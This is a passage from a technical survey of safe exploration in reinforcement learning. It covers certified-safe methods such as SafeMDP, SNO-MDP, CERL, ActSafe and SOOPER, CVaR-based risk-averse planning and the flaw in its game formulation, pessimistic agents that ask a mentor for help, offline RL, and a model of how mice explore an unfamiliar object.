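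1. The score is high enough. For some state $s'$ that is already certified, $l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$, where $d$ is distance and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change.
2. The agent can reach the state in one step from the certified area.
3. The agent can get back to the certified area from there, passing only through states whose scores are high enough.

For example, if the lower bound at the rover's position is 0.5 above the threshold and the score changes by at most 0.1 per metre, every place within 5 metres passes the first check. The third check then excludes any of these places that the rover could enter but not leave.

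The agent chooses what to measure next only from certified states where a favourable measurement could certify new states. It picks the one it is least sure about and takes the shortest safe path there. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state that any method could safely reach from the same start, up to a chosen accuracy.

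In a Mars test by its developers, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in a 120-by-70-metre area in 525 iterations. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return got stuck. Another checked that the rover could return but ignored the safety score, and it eventually attempted a dangerous slope. A third kept all the safety checks but didn't seek measurements that could extend the certified area. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the ground.

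The experiment used much looser bounds than the theorem requires. The theorem sets

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

where $B$ limits how irregular the score can be, $\gamma_t$ is the most that $t$ measurements can reveal, and $\delta$ is now the permitted probability of failure. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, a failure probability of 5% would require an interval of about 90 standard deviations on each side at the first measurement. The experiment used $\beta = 2$, or 1.4 standard deviations. For a state right at the limit, the model itself then gives about an 8% chance that the score is too low. Turchetta and colleagues say that this choice aims at safety in each iteration separately, as Moldovan and Abbeel's does. They added some margin by setting the limit at 25 degrees for a rover that could climb 30.

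They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration. With their settings, a 5-metre step between neighbouring squares is more than five standard deviations from the prior mean. On terrain with narrow crevasses, the same settings could lead the algorithm to certify a route that crosses one.

### SNO-MDP: adding a reward

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) extends SafeMDP's reward-free setting with a reward that the agent also has to learn. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the certified area as SafeMDP does. It then stays inside this area and maximises an optimistic estimate of the reward, where the optimism works like an exploration bonus.

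Finishing the first stage before starting the second wastes time on places that offer little reward. Wachi and Sui therefore test whether further expansion could increase reward. They compute the best policy under the assumptions that every place that might be safe is safe, that places outside the certified area give the highest rewards consistent with the data, and that places inside give the lowest. If this policy never leaves the certified area, expansion stops. A more practical version also weights each outside place by the probability that it is safe, but it loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward.

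On a Mars grid of 40 by 30 squares with an artificial reward, the methods scored as follows, where 1.00 is the reward of an agent that knew the safety scores and rewards in advance:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, stopping rule weighted by probability | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, stopping rule | 0.78 |
| SNO-MDP, full expansion first | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. The agent that scored 1.00 obeyed the same safety rule as the others, so they scored lower because they had to learn, and the table doesn't show how much the rule itself reduces reward. It does show that unnecessary safety exploration can reduce reward substantially, since the stopping rule raised the score from 0.49 to 0.78 without allowing riskier actions.

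### CERL: safe learning from images

A robot with a camera has too many possible states to certify one by one. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) introduced CERL, which certifies whole policies instead. CERL trains several neural networks to predict what will happen next, and a policy is acceptable if its expected cost stays within the limit under every one of them.

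CERL improves its policy gradually, and a barrier keeps each version acceptable. In the notation used for cost limits, it maximises

$$J(\pi) + \eta \log\big(\hat c - C_{\text{worst}}(\pi)\big)$$

where $C_{\text{worst}}$ is the cost in the most pessimistic model and $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls without limit as the cost approaches $\hat c$, so the optimiser turns away before it gets there. It also takes smaller steps near the edge.

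The test used three Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot moves among obstacles. Each episode had 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. CERL stayed within the limit throughout training on all three tasks. Two earlier methods, CPO and LAMBDA, needed about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to meet it. CERL's final reward was slightly below LAMBDA's on one task.

The guarantee behind the barrier depends on conditions that As and colleagues consider hard to verify in practice, and it covers only expected cost. If each step in contact with an obstacle costs 1, a limit of 25 permits 25 such steps per episode. That may be acceptable for a robot that brushes against boxes, but the limit offers no protection against a collision that destroys the robot.

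### ActSafe: exploring in order to enlarge the safe set

CERL focuses on improving the reward within the set of policies it considers safe. The best policy may lie outside this set, and the agent may never collect the data that would show that this policy is safe. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adds a phase in which the agent ignores the reward. In each episode of this phase, the agent considers only the policies that are acceptable in every plausible model, and chooses the one expected to pass through the situations where its model is most uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies become acceptable. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising the reward.

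Under assumptions about smoothness and noise, they prove that with high probability every episode stays within the cost limit. After enough episodes, the agent also comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy it can reach by safe expansion from its starting policies. The bound on the number of episodes needed grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64, and for episodes of 100 steps the sixth power alone is a trillion. In the experiments closest to the theory, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent explored for ten episodes.

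ActSafe incurred no safety cost in those ten episodes. A version that used only the average model broke the limit, as did an explorer with no safety constraint. ActSafe also settled at a lower reward than the other two, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses several neural networks, as CERL does. A network with random initial weights cannot predict danger, so the agent first collected 200 episodes of 1,000 steps each without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. This warm-up made up less than 5% of the data and could represent training under supervision, but the safety results cover only what came after it. In those results, ActSafe broke the limit much less than LAMBDA, CPO and a third method, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. On three harder tasks, where the robot received a reward only at the goal, ActSafe did far better than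 an agent that pursued only the reward, and it exceeded the limit once.

### SOOPER: optimistic plans with a cautious fallback

An agent that spends its first episodes only on reducing uncertainty may earn very little reward during them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* criticizes ActSafe for this and presents an alternative, SOOPER, which pursues reward and information together. The designer supplies a conservative policy $\hat\pi$, for example one trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent follows its own, less conservative policy as long as it can still switch to $\hat\pi$ without violating the safety constraint.

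Before each action, the agent adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of what is still to come:

$$\Phi = \sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, \hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ is the estimated cost of taking the proposed action and then following $\hat\pi$ forever. The agent takes the action if $\Phi$ is below the limit and otherwise follows $\hat\pi$. For example, if the limit is 5 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 2, it may take an action with a discounted estimated future cost of 2.5, but not one with 3.5.

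The estimate is pessimistic because each step's cost includes a penalty for uncertainty. Under SOOPER's assumptions, this makes $\hat Q_c$ at least as high as the cost in the worst plausible environment, and SOOPER satisfies the limit in every episode with high probability. The penalty used in the theory is large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a state of four numbers, an uncertainty of one hundredth of the random noise adds about three times the maximum cost of a step, even with a narrow confidence interval ($\beta = 1$). An agent that used this penalty would probably follow $\hat\pi$ almost always until it had a lot of data.

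The agent trains its ambitious policy in simulation, where mistakes do no damage. Whenever the real agent would have to fall back on the cautious policy $\hat\pi$, the simulated episode ends, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that $\hat\pi$ would have collected from there. Approaching danger therefore earns no more than following $\hat\pi$, and the agent learns to look for safe ways to earn more. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP, so standard learning algorithms can solve it without tuning a penalty weight for the safety constraint.

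The paper reports that SOOPER was substantially safer and earned more reward than competing methods on Safety Gym and on RWRL, a second set of simulated control tasks. It also reports safe learning on real hardware.

### What each method has to assume

No method can certify anything without some initial knowledge. The table below lists what each guarantee requires and what it ensures about exploration or reward.

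| Method | The designer must supply | Must change smoothly | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A prior that links different places | Nothing | None |
| SafeMDP | Safe starting states and exact transitions | Safety score | Everything the agent could safely reach |
| SNO-MDP | Safe starting states and exact transitions | Safety score and reward | Best policy in the safely learnable area |
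| ActSafe | At least one safe starting policy | Transitions and cost | Best policy reachable by safe expansion |
| SOOPER | A safe fallback policy | Transitions, reward and cost | Best policy within the cost limit |

SOOPER has the strictest requirement for its starting policy, which serves as the fallback. From every state, including unvisited ones, the fallback's expected cost must be no higher than that of the best constrained policy. A cautious driver who is safe on familiar roads doesn't qualify unless they can also recover from any skid the learner might get into. The fallback acts much like a mentor who is always available.

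All five methods also need a sound belief. In SafeMDP, SNO-MDP, ActSafe and SOOPER, the agent's uncertainty must be calibrated, meaning that the true values lie inside its calculated intervals with high probability. If the intervals are too narrow, the agent will certify dangerous places as safe. A return constraint saves the designer from listing hazards in the reward, but the agent must still predict them.

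The traveller's untried route violates the smoothness assumption. The traveller learns nothing about it from the known route, so could never certify it as safe through careful expansion.

### How this exploration differs from Bayes-optimal exploration

A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the ability to return against reward, while an agent under a return constraint must always keep that ability. Their behavior differs most clearly when an irreversible move is good. Suppose a rover can stay at camp, which is worth 60 points, or go down a cliff to a valley that is certainly worth 100, but it can't climb back up. The valley isn't a trap, because high reward is available there, and the Bayes-optimal rover goes down at once. A rover that must always be able to return stays at camp and gets 40 fewer points. The designer could prevent this by counting the valley as a second home, but only if they knew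 about it in advance.

Methods that certify places or policies as safe also rule out anything beyond a gap in what they can certify. If a strip of uncertain ground separates two safe plateaus and the rover can't measure the far side from the first, it will never visit the second, however rich that plateau is likely to be. A Bayes-optimal rover would weigh the likely gain against the risk of crossing.

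SafeMDP and the first phase of ActSafe aim to reduce uncertainty, so they also explore places the agent would never want to use, and keep measuring until they are sure enough. Suppose the traveller spends 20 steps checking side roads that lead nowhere useful before setting out on the known route. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay alone reduces a return of 60 to 49. SNO-MDP's stopping rule avoids much of this unnecessary exploration, and its probability-weighted version comes closest to a Bayesian calculation of the information's value.

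Regret can be low even when the cost of safety is high. When the traveller can't inspect the new route and $q = 0.1$, staying on the known route has a cost of safety of 30 points. But the known route is the best one the traveller could ever certify, so staying on it has zero regret by the standard of SNO-MDP or ActSafe.

SOOPER's regret is harder to keep low because it is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the environment and obeys the cost limit. If the route were sound, that policy would take it, and a learner that never did would accumulate regret forever. SOOPER can guarantee low regret by this standard because its assumptions rule out cases like the traveller's. But even this comparison leaves out any loss caused by the limit itself, such as the 116 points lost on the Chain with a bound of 25.

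## Policies that guard against the worst outcomes

A designer who doesn't want the traveller to accept a 39% chance of the trap for one extra point can change the objective instead of adding a constraint. A common choice is to replace expected return with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes CVaR as a gold standard in banking regulation.

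### Averaging the worst cases

Let $G$ be the return, and let $\mathrm{VaR}_u(G)$ be its $u$-quantile, the smallest value that $G$ stays at or below with probability at least $u$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du$$

Suppose the traveller can't inspect the new route and $q = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, half of the worst fifth of outcomes are traps worth 0 and the other half are successful trips worth 100, so the CVaR is 50. The known route always returns 60, so the traveller takes it, although the new route has an expected return of 90.

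For any $q$ below $\alpha$, the new route has a CVaR of $100(1 - q/\alpha)$, so the traveller takes it only if $q$ is at most $0.4\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the expected return, so the threshold is 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.025$, the threshold is 0.01, the same as with a penalty of 3,900 points for destruction. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the return of the worst possible outcome.

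### Unknown environments and bad luck

The "outcomes" in this definition can be total returns or whole environments. Suppose route A is permanently unsound with probability 0.1. Route B is the same for everyone, but on each trip a rockfall has probability 0.1 of sweeping the traveller into the trap. For a single trip, both routes return 0 with probability 0.1 and 100 otherwise, so the CVaR of the total return at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 50 for both.

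Epistemic CVaR first averages the return within each environment, then averages those results over the worst environments. For route A, the average return is 0 with probability 0.1 and 100 with probability 0.9, so its epistemic CVaR is still 50. Route B has only one possible environment, with an average return of 90, so its epistemic CVaR is 90. A traveller with this objective therefore takes route B.

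Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, consider the epistemic version more relevant to learning. Their example is autonomous driving, where they think most uncertainty comes from missing information rather than chance. The epistemic version also suits a policy that runs many times, because random variation between runs then averages out, as Rigter (2022) notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. An operator sending a thousand vehicles down route B can plan for a hundred losses, but a passenger in one of them would probably prefer the CVaR of the total return.

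### An adversary with a budget

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the total return in a BAMDP, so their objective covers both kinds of uncertainty. They use a second formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_\xi \mathbb{E}[\xi G] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1$$

An imaginary adversary multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor $\xi$ to make the expected return as low as possible. Each factor can be at most $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the adversary can raise a 10% chance of the trap to 50%, which lowers the new route's expected return to 50, the CVaR calculated above.

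In a BAMDP the adversary can put more prior weight on bad environments, make bad transitions more likely within each environment, or do both. Rigter and colleagues prove that, for every environment and history, the factor by which the adversary multiplies the prior weight times the factors by which it multiplies all the transition probabilities must not exceed $1/\alpha$. If $1/\alpha$ is 5, an adversary that doubles the weight on bad slopes can make a run of failed climbs on them at most 2.5 times as likely.

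They turn this into a game in which the agent and the adversary take turns. The state contains the physical state, the history and a number $y$, which starts at $\alpha$. After the agent picks an action, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor of at most $1/y$. If the factor for the state that occurs is $\xi$, then $y$ becomes $y\xi$. Suppose $y = 0.2$ and the rover's belief gives a climb a 50% chance of failing. If the adversary makes failure certain, it doubles that probability, so $y$ becomes 0.4 and a factor of at most 2.5 remains for later steps.

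The search algorithm, RA-BAMCP, extends BAMCP's tree search to this game. Simulations favour actions that look good for the agent and changes to the probabilities that look bad for it. The adversary can choose from infinitely many changes, so the search starts with a few and gradually adds more, using a statistical model of the results to pick promising ones. Unlike BAMCP, it can't use root sampling, because it needs the forecast probabilities to work out which changes the budget allows. It therefore has to compute a posterior at each new point in the tree, which rules out complex priors.

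### Results in betting and driving

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. They ran 2,000 episodes for each setting, drawing a new environment from the prior each time. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 units in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning, which averages 10/11 under the prior. In the driving task, a car chooses between four types of road. A section of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, while a section of lane takes 7 or 8. The highway averages 4.25 units per section and the lane 7.17, but after a single slow section, the highway's expected time rises to about 8.3.

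| Task and planner | Expected return | CVaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, BAMCP | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0.00 |
| Betting, RA-BAMCP, $\alpha=0.2$ | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0.00 |
| Betting, RA-BAMCP, $\alpha=0.03$ | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |
| Driving, BAMCP | 50.16 | 21.46 | 5.56 |
| Driving, RA-BAMCP, $\alpha=0.2$ | 38.33 | 27.76 | 18.91 |
| Driving, RA-BAMCP, $\alpha=0.03$ | 29.56 | 25.41 | 23.51 |

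The loss of expected return here is the counterpart of the cost of safety under a constraint. In the betting game at $\alpha = 0.2$, the agent gave up 12.5 points of expected return to raise its CVaR by 3.0, a gain only about twice its standard error. At $\alpha = 0.03$, it kept its starting 10 and gave up almost 50 points of expected return. This behavior fits the objective because the agent would lose its first bet with probability 1/11 (about 9%), so the worst 3% of outcomes would all begin with a loss.

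The improvement in driving is much clearer. At $\alpha = 0.03$, the average over the worst 3% of journeys rose by 18 points, while expected return fell by 20.6. At $\alpha = 0.2$, some of the protection may be possible with a much smaller loss of expected return than RA-BAMCP's. A competing method, which improves a policy by small adjustments, reached a CVaR of 24.70 with an expected return of 49.67, which is about half of RA-BAMCP's gain for a loss within the margin of error. However, this method was unreliable, and its CVaR in the betting game at $\alpha = 0.03$ was only 2.90.

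The mean MDP underestimates the probability of runs of failures, so it is a poor basis for risk-averse planning. In the betting game, it gives a 0.8% chance of losing the first two bets, while the actual prior gives 5%. At $\alpha = 0.03$, a CVaR method that planned with the mean MDP placed bets and ended with nothing in its worst 3% of games.

### A flaw in the game

The best policy in the game does not always have the highest possible CVaR, as Rigter and colleagues had claimed it does. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the earlier result behind the claim and lists the Bayesian version among the affected methods.

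Suppose a traveller is equally likely to arrive at a northern or a southern camp. The southern camp is worth 80. At the northern camp, the traveller can take 50 for certain or a gamble that pays 0 or 200 with equal probability. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the CVaR over the whole trip is 50 if the traveller plans to take the 50 and 40 if the traveller plans to gamble. No random mixture of the two plans does better than 50.

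The game nevertheless has a value of 60. If the adversary makes the northern camp certain, it has no budget left, and the agent takes the gamble, which is then worth its average of 100. The adversary's best choice is to raise the probability of the northern camp to 2/3, which makes both options there worth 50. The total is then 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 80 = 60. A real traveller can't achieve this value, because there is no adversary whose remaining budget it could observe before choosing.

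The formula is still correct for the CVaR of a fixed policy. It can fail for policies that depend on the remaining budget, and Godbout and Durand prove that the game's value for such a policy is never below its real CVaR. They also give an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting $\alpha$, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk. The returns in the table above are unaffected, since Rigter and colleagues measured them by running the policies. But RA-BAMCP has no guarantee that more computation would lead it to the best policy.

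### CVaR as a concave utility

A third formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, avoids the adversary:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z \mathbb{E}[u_z(G)], \qquad u_z(x) = z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\max\{0,\, z - x\}$$

For a fixed $z$, the function $u_z$ rises with slope $1/\alpha$ up to $z$ and is flat above it, so it is concave. The highest CVaR that any policy can reach is therefore

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_\pi) = \max_z \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[u_z(G_\pi)]$$

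If $z^*$ and $\pi^*$ jointly attain this maximum, then $\pi^*$ also maximises the expectation of $u_{z^*}$. A CVaR-optimal policy therefore maximises the expected value of a concave function of the return, as a risk-averse agent does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

If the earlier traveller, with $q = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, can inspect the new route first, the best $z$ is 99. Returns of 99 and 100 then have a utility of 99, the known route's return of 60 has a utility of −96, and the trap has a utility of −396. Inspecting has an expected utility of 79.2, which is also its CVaR, while taking the new route without inspection has an expected utility of 49.5.

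The best $z$ depends on the problem. If the traveller can't inspect, the best $z$ falls from 99 to 60. So although a utility function can explain a CVaR agent's choices in any one problem, no single function explains them in every problem. The flat part of $u_z$ also makes the agent indifferent to improvements among its good outcomes. Rigter's thesis shows that several policies can share the highest CVaR in a known MDP, and gives an algorithm that picks the one with the best expected return.

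This formula suggests another way to plan. The designer fixes $z$, finds the policy with the highest expected utility, and repeats this for other values of $z$. Researchers have often considered this approach inefficient because the policy has to depend on the reward collected so far, which can take infinitely many values. But BAMCP's search tree already records the history, so BAMCP could in principle run this search for each $z$ and still use root sampling.

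### Changing one's mind on the way

An agent that recalculates CVaR from the remaining outcomes at every step may abandon its plan. Suppose the southern camp is worth 300 instead of 80, and $\alpha$ is still 0.5. The worst half of outcomes now consists of all the trips to the northern camp, so the best plan in advance is to take the gamble there, for a CVaR of 100. But once the traveller reaches the northern camp, the gamble's CVaR is 0, because the worst half of the remaining outcomes pays nothing, so the traveller takes the certain 50. This change of plan lowers the CVaR calculated at the start from 100 to 50.

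*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen, Dayan and Langdon, 2025) describes two versions of CVaR that avoid such reversals. Precommitted CVaR keeps to the original plan by adjusting the risk level as events unfold. At the northern camp the level becomes 1, and the traveller takes the gamble. Nested CVaR applies $\alpha$ to the next step's value at every step, so the traveller plans from the start to take the 50 and then does so.

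Nested CVaR is easier to compute but can be far more cautious than its $\alpha$ suggests. It gives the adversary a new budget at each step, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ the adversary can make a sequence of six events up to $5^6$, or 15,625, times as likely. To protect against the worst fifth of whole lifetimes, a designer would have to choose a much higher $\alpha$ for each step.

### How risk aversion changes exploration

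Even slight risk aversion can stop exploration that is barely worthwhile. With four steps left, the Bayes-optimal learner tries the unknown slot machine because this raises its expected total from 2.4 to 2.433. Much of that total comes from rare runs of successes. At $\alpha = 0.95$, which leaves out only the best 5% of outcomes, the exploratory plan has a CVaR of 2.35, and the learner stays with the known machine.

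Risk aversion can also lead to more inspection of the untried route. The CVaR traveller makes the same choices as a risk-neutral one who believes the chance of an unsound route is $q/\alpha$, or 1 if $q$ exceeds $\alpha$. At $q = 0.01$, the risk-neutral traveller takes the route without inspecting it. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the CVaR traveller acts as though $q$ were 0.05, so it inspects first. This lowers its expected return by 0.4 points and removes the risk of the trap.

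With stronger risk aversion, the traveller stops inspecting. At $q = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the objective counts only the cases in which the route is unsound. In those cases an inspection wastes a step, and the traveller ends with 59.4 instead of 60. It therefore takes the known route without inspecting, and its expected return falls from 95 to 60. Inspecting would also have prevented every fall into the trap, so the 35-point loss brings no additional protection from the trap.

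Eriksson and Dimitrakakis conclude from their experiments that risk-averse policies explore less, but the evidence is limited. Over about 100 runs of their grid task, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically on average, while risk-seeking agents explored too much and had higher regret. In a second task, pricing financial options, the agent with epistemic CVaR was overly cautious.

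### The worst plausible model

CVaR weighs bad outcomes by their probability, whereas a robust method maximises the return in the worst of a set of plausible environments. Rigter points out that the robust approach can reduce performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use the approach for harms that the designer can't describe. Their agent ranks environments by posterior probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then follows the policy

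$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_M^\pi(h)$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the resulting set, $h$ is the history so far and $V_M^\pi(h)$ is the expected return from there in environment $M$.

A small change in $\beta$ can change the policy abruptly. Suppose the traveller is 90% sure that the new route is sound. With $\beta = 0.85$, the set contains only the possibility that the route is sound, so the traveller takes it. With $\beta = 0.95$, the set contains both possibilities, so the traveller stays on the known route. The traveller doesn't inspect the new route in either case, even though inspecting it is safe and informative.

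Pessimism discourages exploration, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor. At each step the agent samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks for help if the mentor's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero.

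Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a sufficiently simple program can recognise. The probability that the agent itself never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight on the true environment $\mu$. The proof uses a second environment, $\mu_E$, which behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can separate the two, so this ratio never changes. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ almost certainly stays in the agent's set, where it makes the worst-case value of causing $E$ zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor.

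Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors have to give a similar environment half the prior weight, but such an environment can determine a pessimistic agent's choice with very little weight, as long as it is in the set. This is why the guarantee covers harms nobody has listed. It also applies to harmless novelties, so the agent is equally unlikely to be the first to climb a safe slope.

The required $\beta$ can be very close to 1. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 0.01, a 95% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.999995$. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the weight on the true environment. The theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing $E$. The agent is also computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models.

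The pessimistic agent can do better than simply imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

### Learning from a fixed set of data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on recorded data and can't collect more until it is deployed. If it plans in a model fitted to the data, it tends to exploit gaps in the data where the model overestimates returns. Many methods therefore penalise actions that the data don't cover.

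*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) makes the strength of this pessimism adjustable. Its method, PhyB, draws $N$ models from the belief and keeps the $k$ that predict the lowest value for a given action. It then weights each by $\exp(-v/\lambda)$, where $v$ is the predicted value. If the kept models predict 60, 80 and 100 and $\lambda$ is 20, the weighted value is about 68, between the worst case of 60 and the plain average of 80. Raising $k$ makes the agent less pessimistic, and raising $N$ makes it more so.

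PhyB achieved leading results on standard benchmarks. Lin and colleagues describe its value estimate as a strict lower bound on the true return if the true dynamics are among the sampled models. But even under that condition, their formula allows the estimate to exceed the true return by an average of up to $\lambda\gamma\ln k/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 159 times $\lambda$ for $k = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

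The alternative is to let the agent keep learning after deployment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent with memory to maximise expected return over a posterior of world models, without penalising unfamiliar actions. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the principle as treating unseen actions as uncertain rather than assuming they are bad or good.

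The difference matters most when the data come from poor decisions. Suppose every record shows someone playing a slot machine that pays 0.2, and nobody has tried the machine next to it. A strong enough penalty keeps the agent on the first machine forever, whereas an agent with a uniform prior expects the second to pay 0.5 and tries it immediately. In a bandit experiment by Ni and colleagues, the Bayesian approach likewise did well on low-quality data, while conservative methods failed. Their full algorithm, NEUBAY, was competitive with leading conservative methods on two sets of benchmarks and set new records on seven datasets.

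Without a penalty, the agent needs another way to avoid overestimating values, and Ni and colleagues report that simulating several hundred steps ahead was essential. Their results don't settle which approach is better when a mistake can be permanent. An agent that adapts can leave a bad slot machine after a few pulls, but if it can't inspect an untried route first, it discovers a trap there only by falling in. Whether it avoids the trap then depends on its prior about what the data don't cover.

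### Mice and an unfamiliar object

Shen and colleagues used a BAMDP with nested CVaR to explain how 26 mice, recorded in an earlier experiment, explored an unfamiliar object in an arena. All the mice first approached cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice then began to approach confidently and later visited less often. Five "intermediate" mice also became confident but didn't reduce their visits, and nine "timid" mice never became confident.

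In the model, a mouse chooses between a nest and the object and imagines that a predator may detect it. It can stay at the object for two, three or four steps, and the risk of detection rises with each step. The mouse represents its belief about the added risk at each step as a Beta distribution, which it updates after every visit. A bonus for exploring the object shrinks during visits and recovers while the mouse is in the nest. This bonus is a simple substitute for a full Bayesian calculation of what the object might be worth.

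No predator ever appeared, so every visit was evidence of safety. In the fitted model, the timid mice benefited little from this evidence because they made only short visits, which reveal nothing about the added risk of a third or fourth step, and because their beliefs were slow to change. By the time the short visits began to look safer, the bonus had run down. Shen and colleagues call this self-censoring. It resembles incomplete learning on a slot machine, but the bonus recovers, so the mouse keeps returning. The model therefore predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually become confident, though the experiment was too short to test this.

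Timid mice generally had a lower fitted $\alpha$ as well as more pessimistic priors, but the data could not separate the effects of the two. A risk-neutral model in which only the priors varied fitted the behaviour equally well, while a model with a common prior and a different $\alpha$ for each mouse did not. The study therefore supports the idea that beliefs about danger shape exploration, but gives little evidence that mice care about CVaR. The same ambiguity arises with the untried route, where a traveller with $q = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ behaves exactly like a risk-neutral one with $q = 0.5$.

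A comparison with nine other mice, which already knew the object but met it in a new setting, supports the same conclusion. The eight brave mice in this group had a higher fitted $\alpha$ than the brave mice facing an unfamiliar object. This would be surprising if $\alpha$ were a stable trait of each animal, and the difference may only reflect what the mice believed. Shen and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen series of environments could separate the explanations, because enough experience corrects a pessimistic prior, while risk aversion still affects behaviour after the animal has nothing left to learn.
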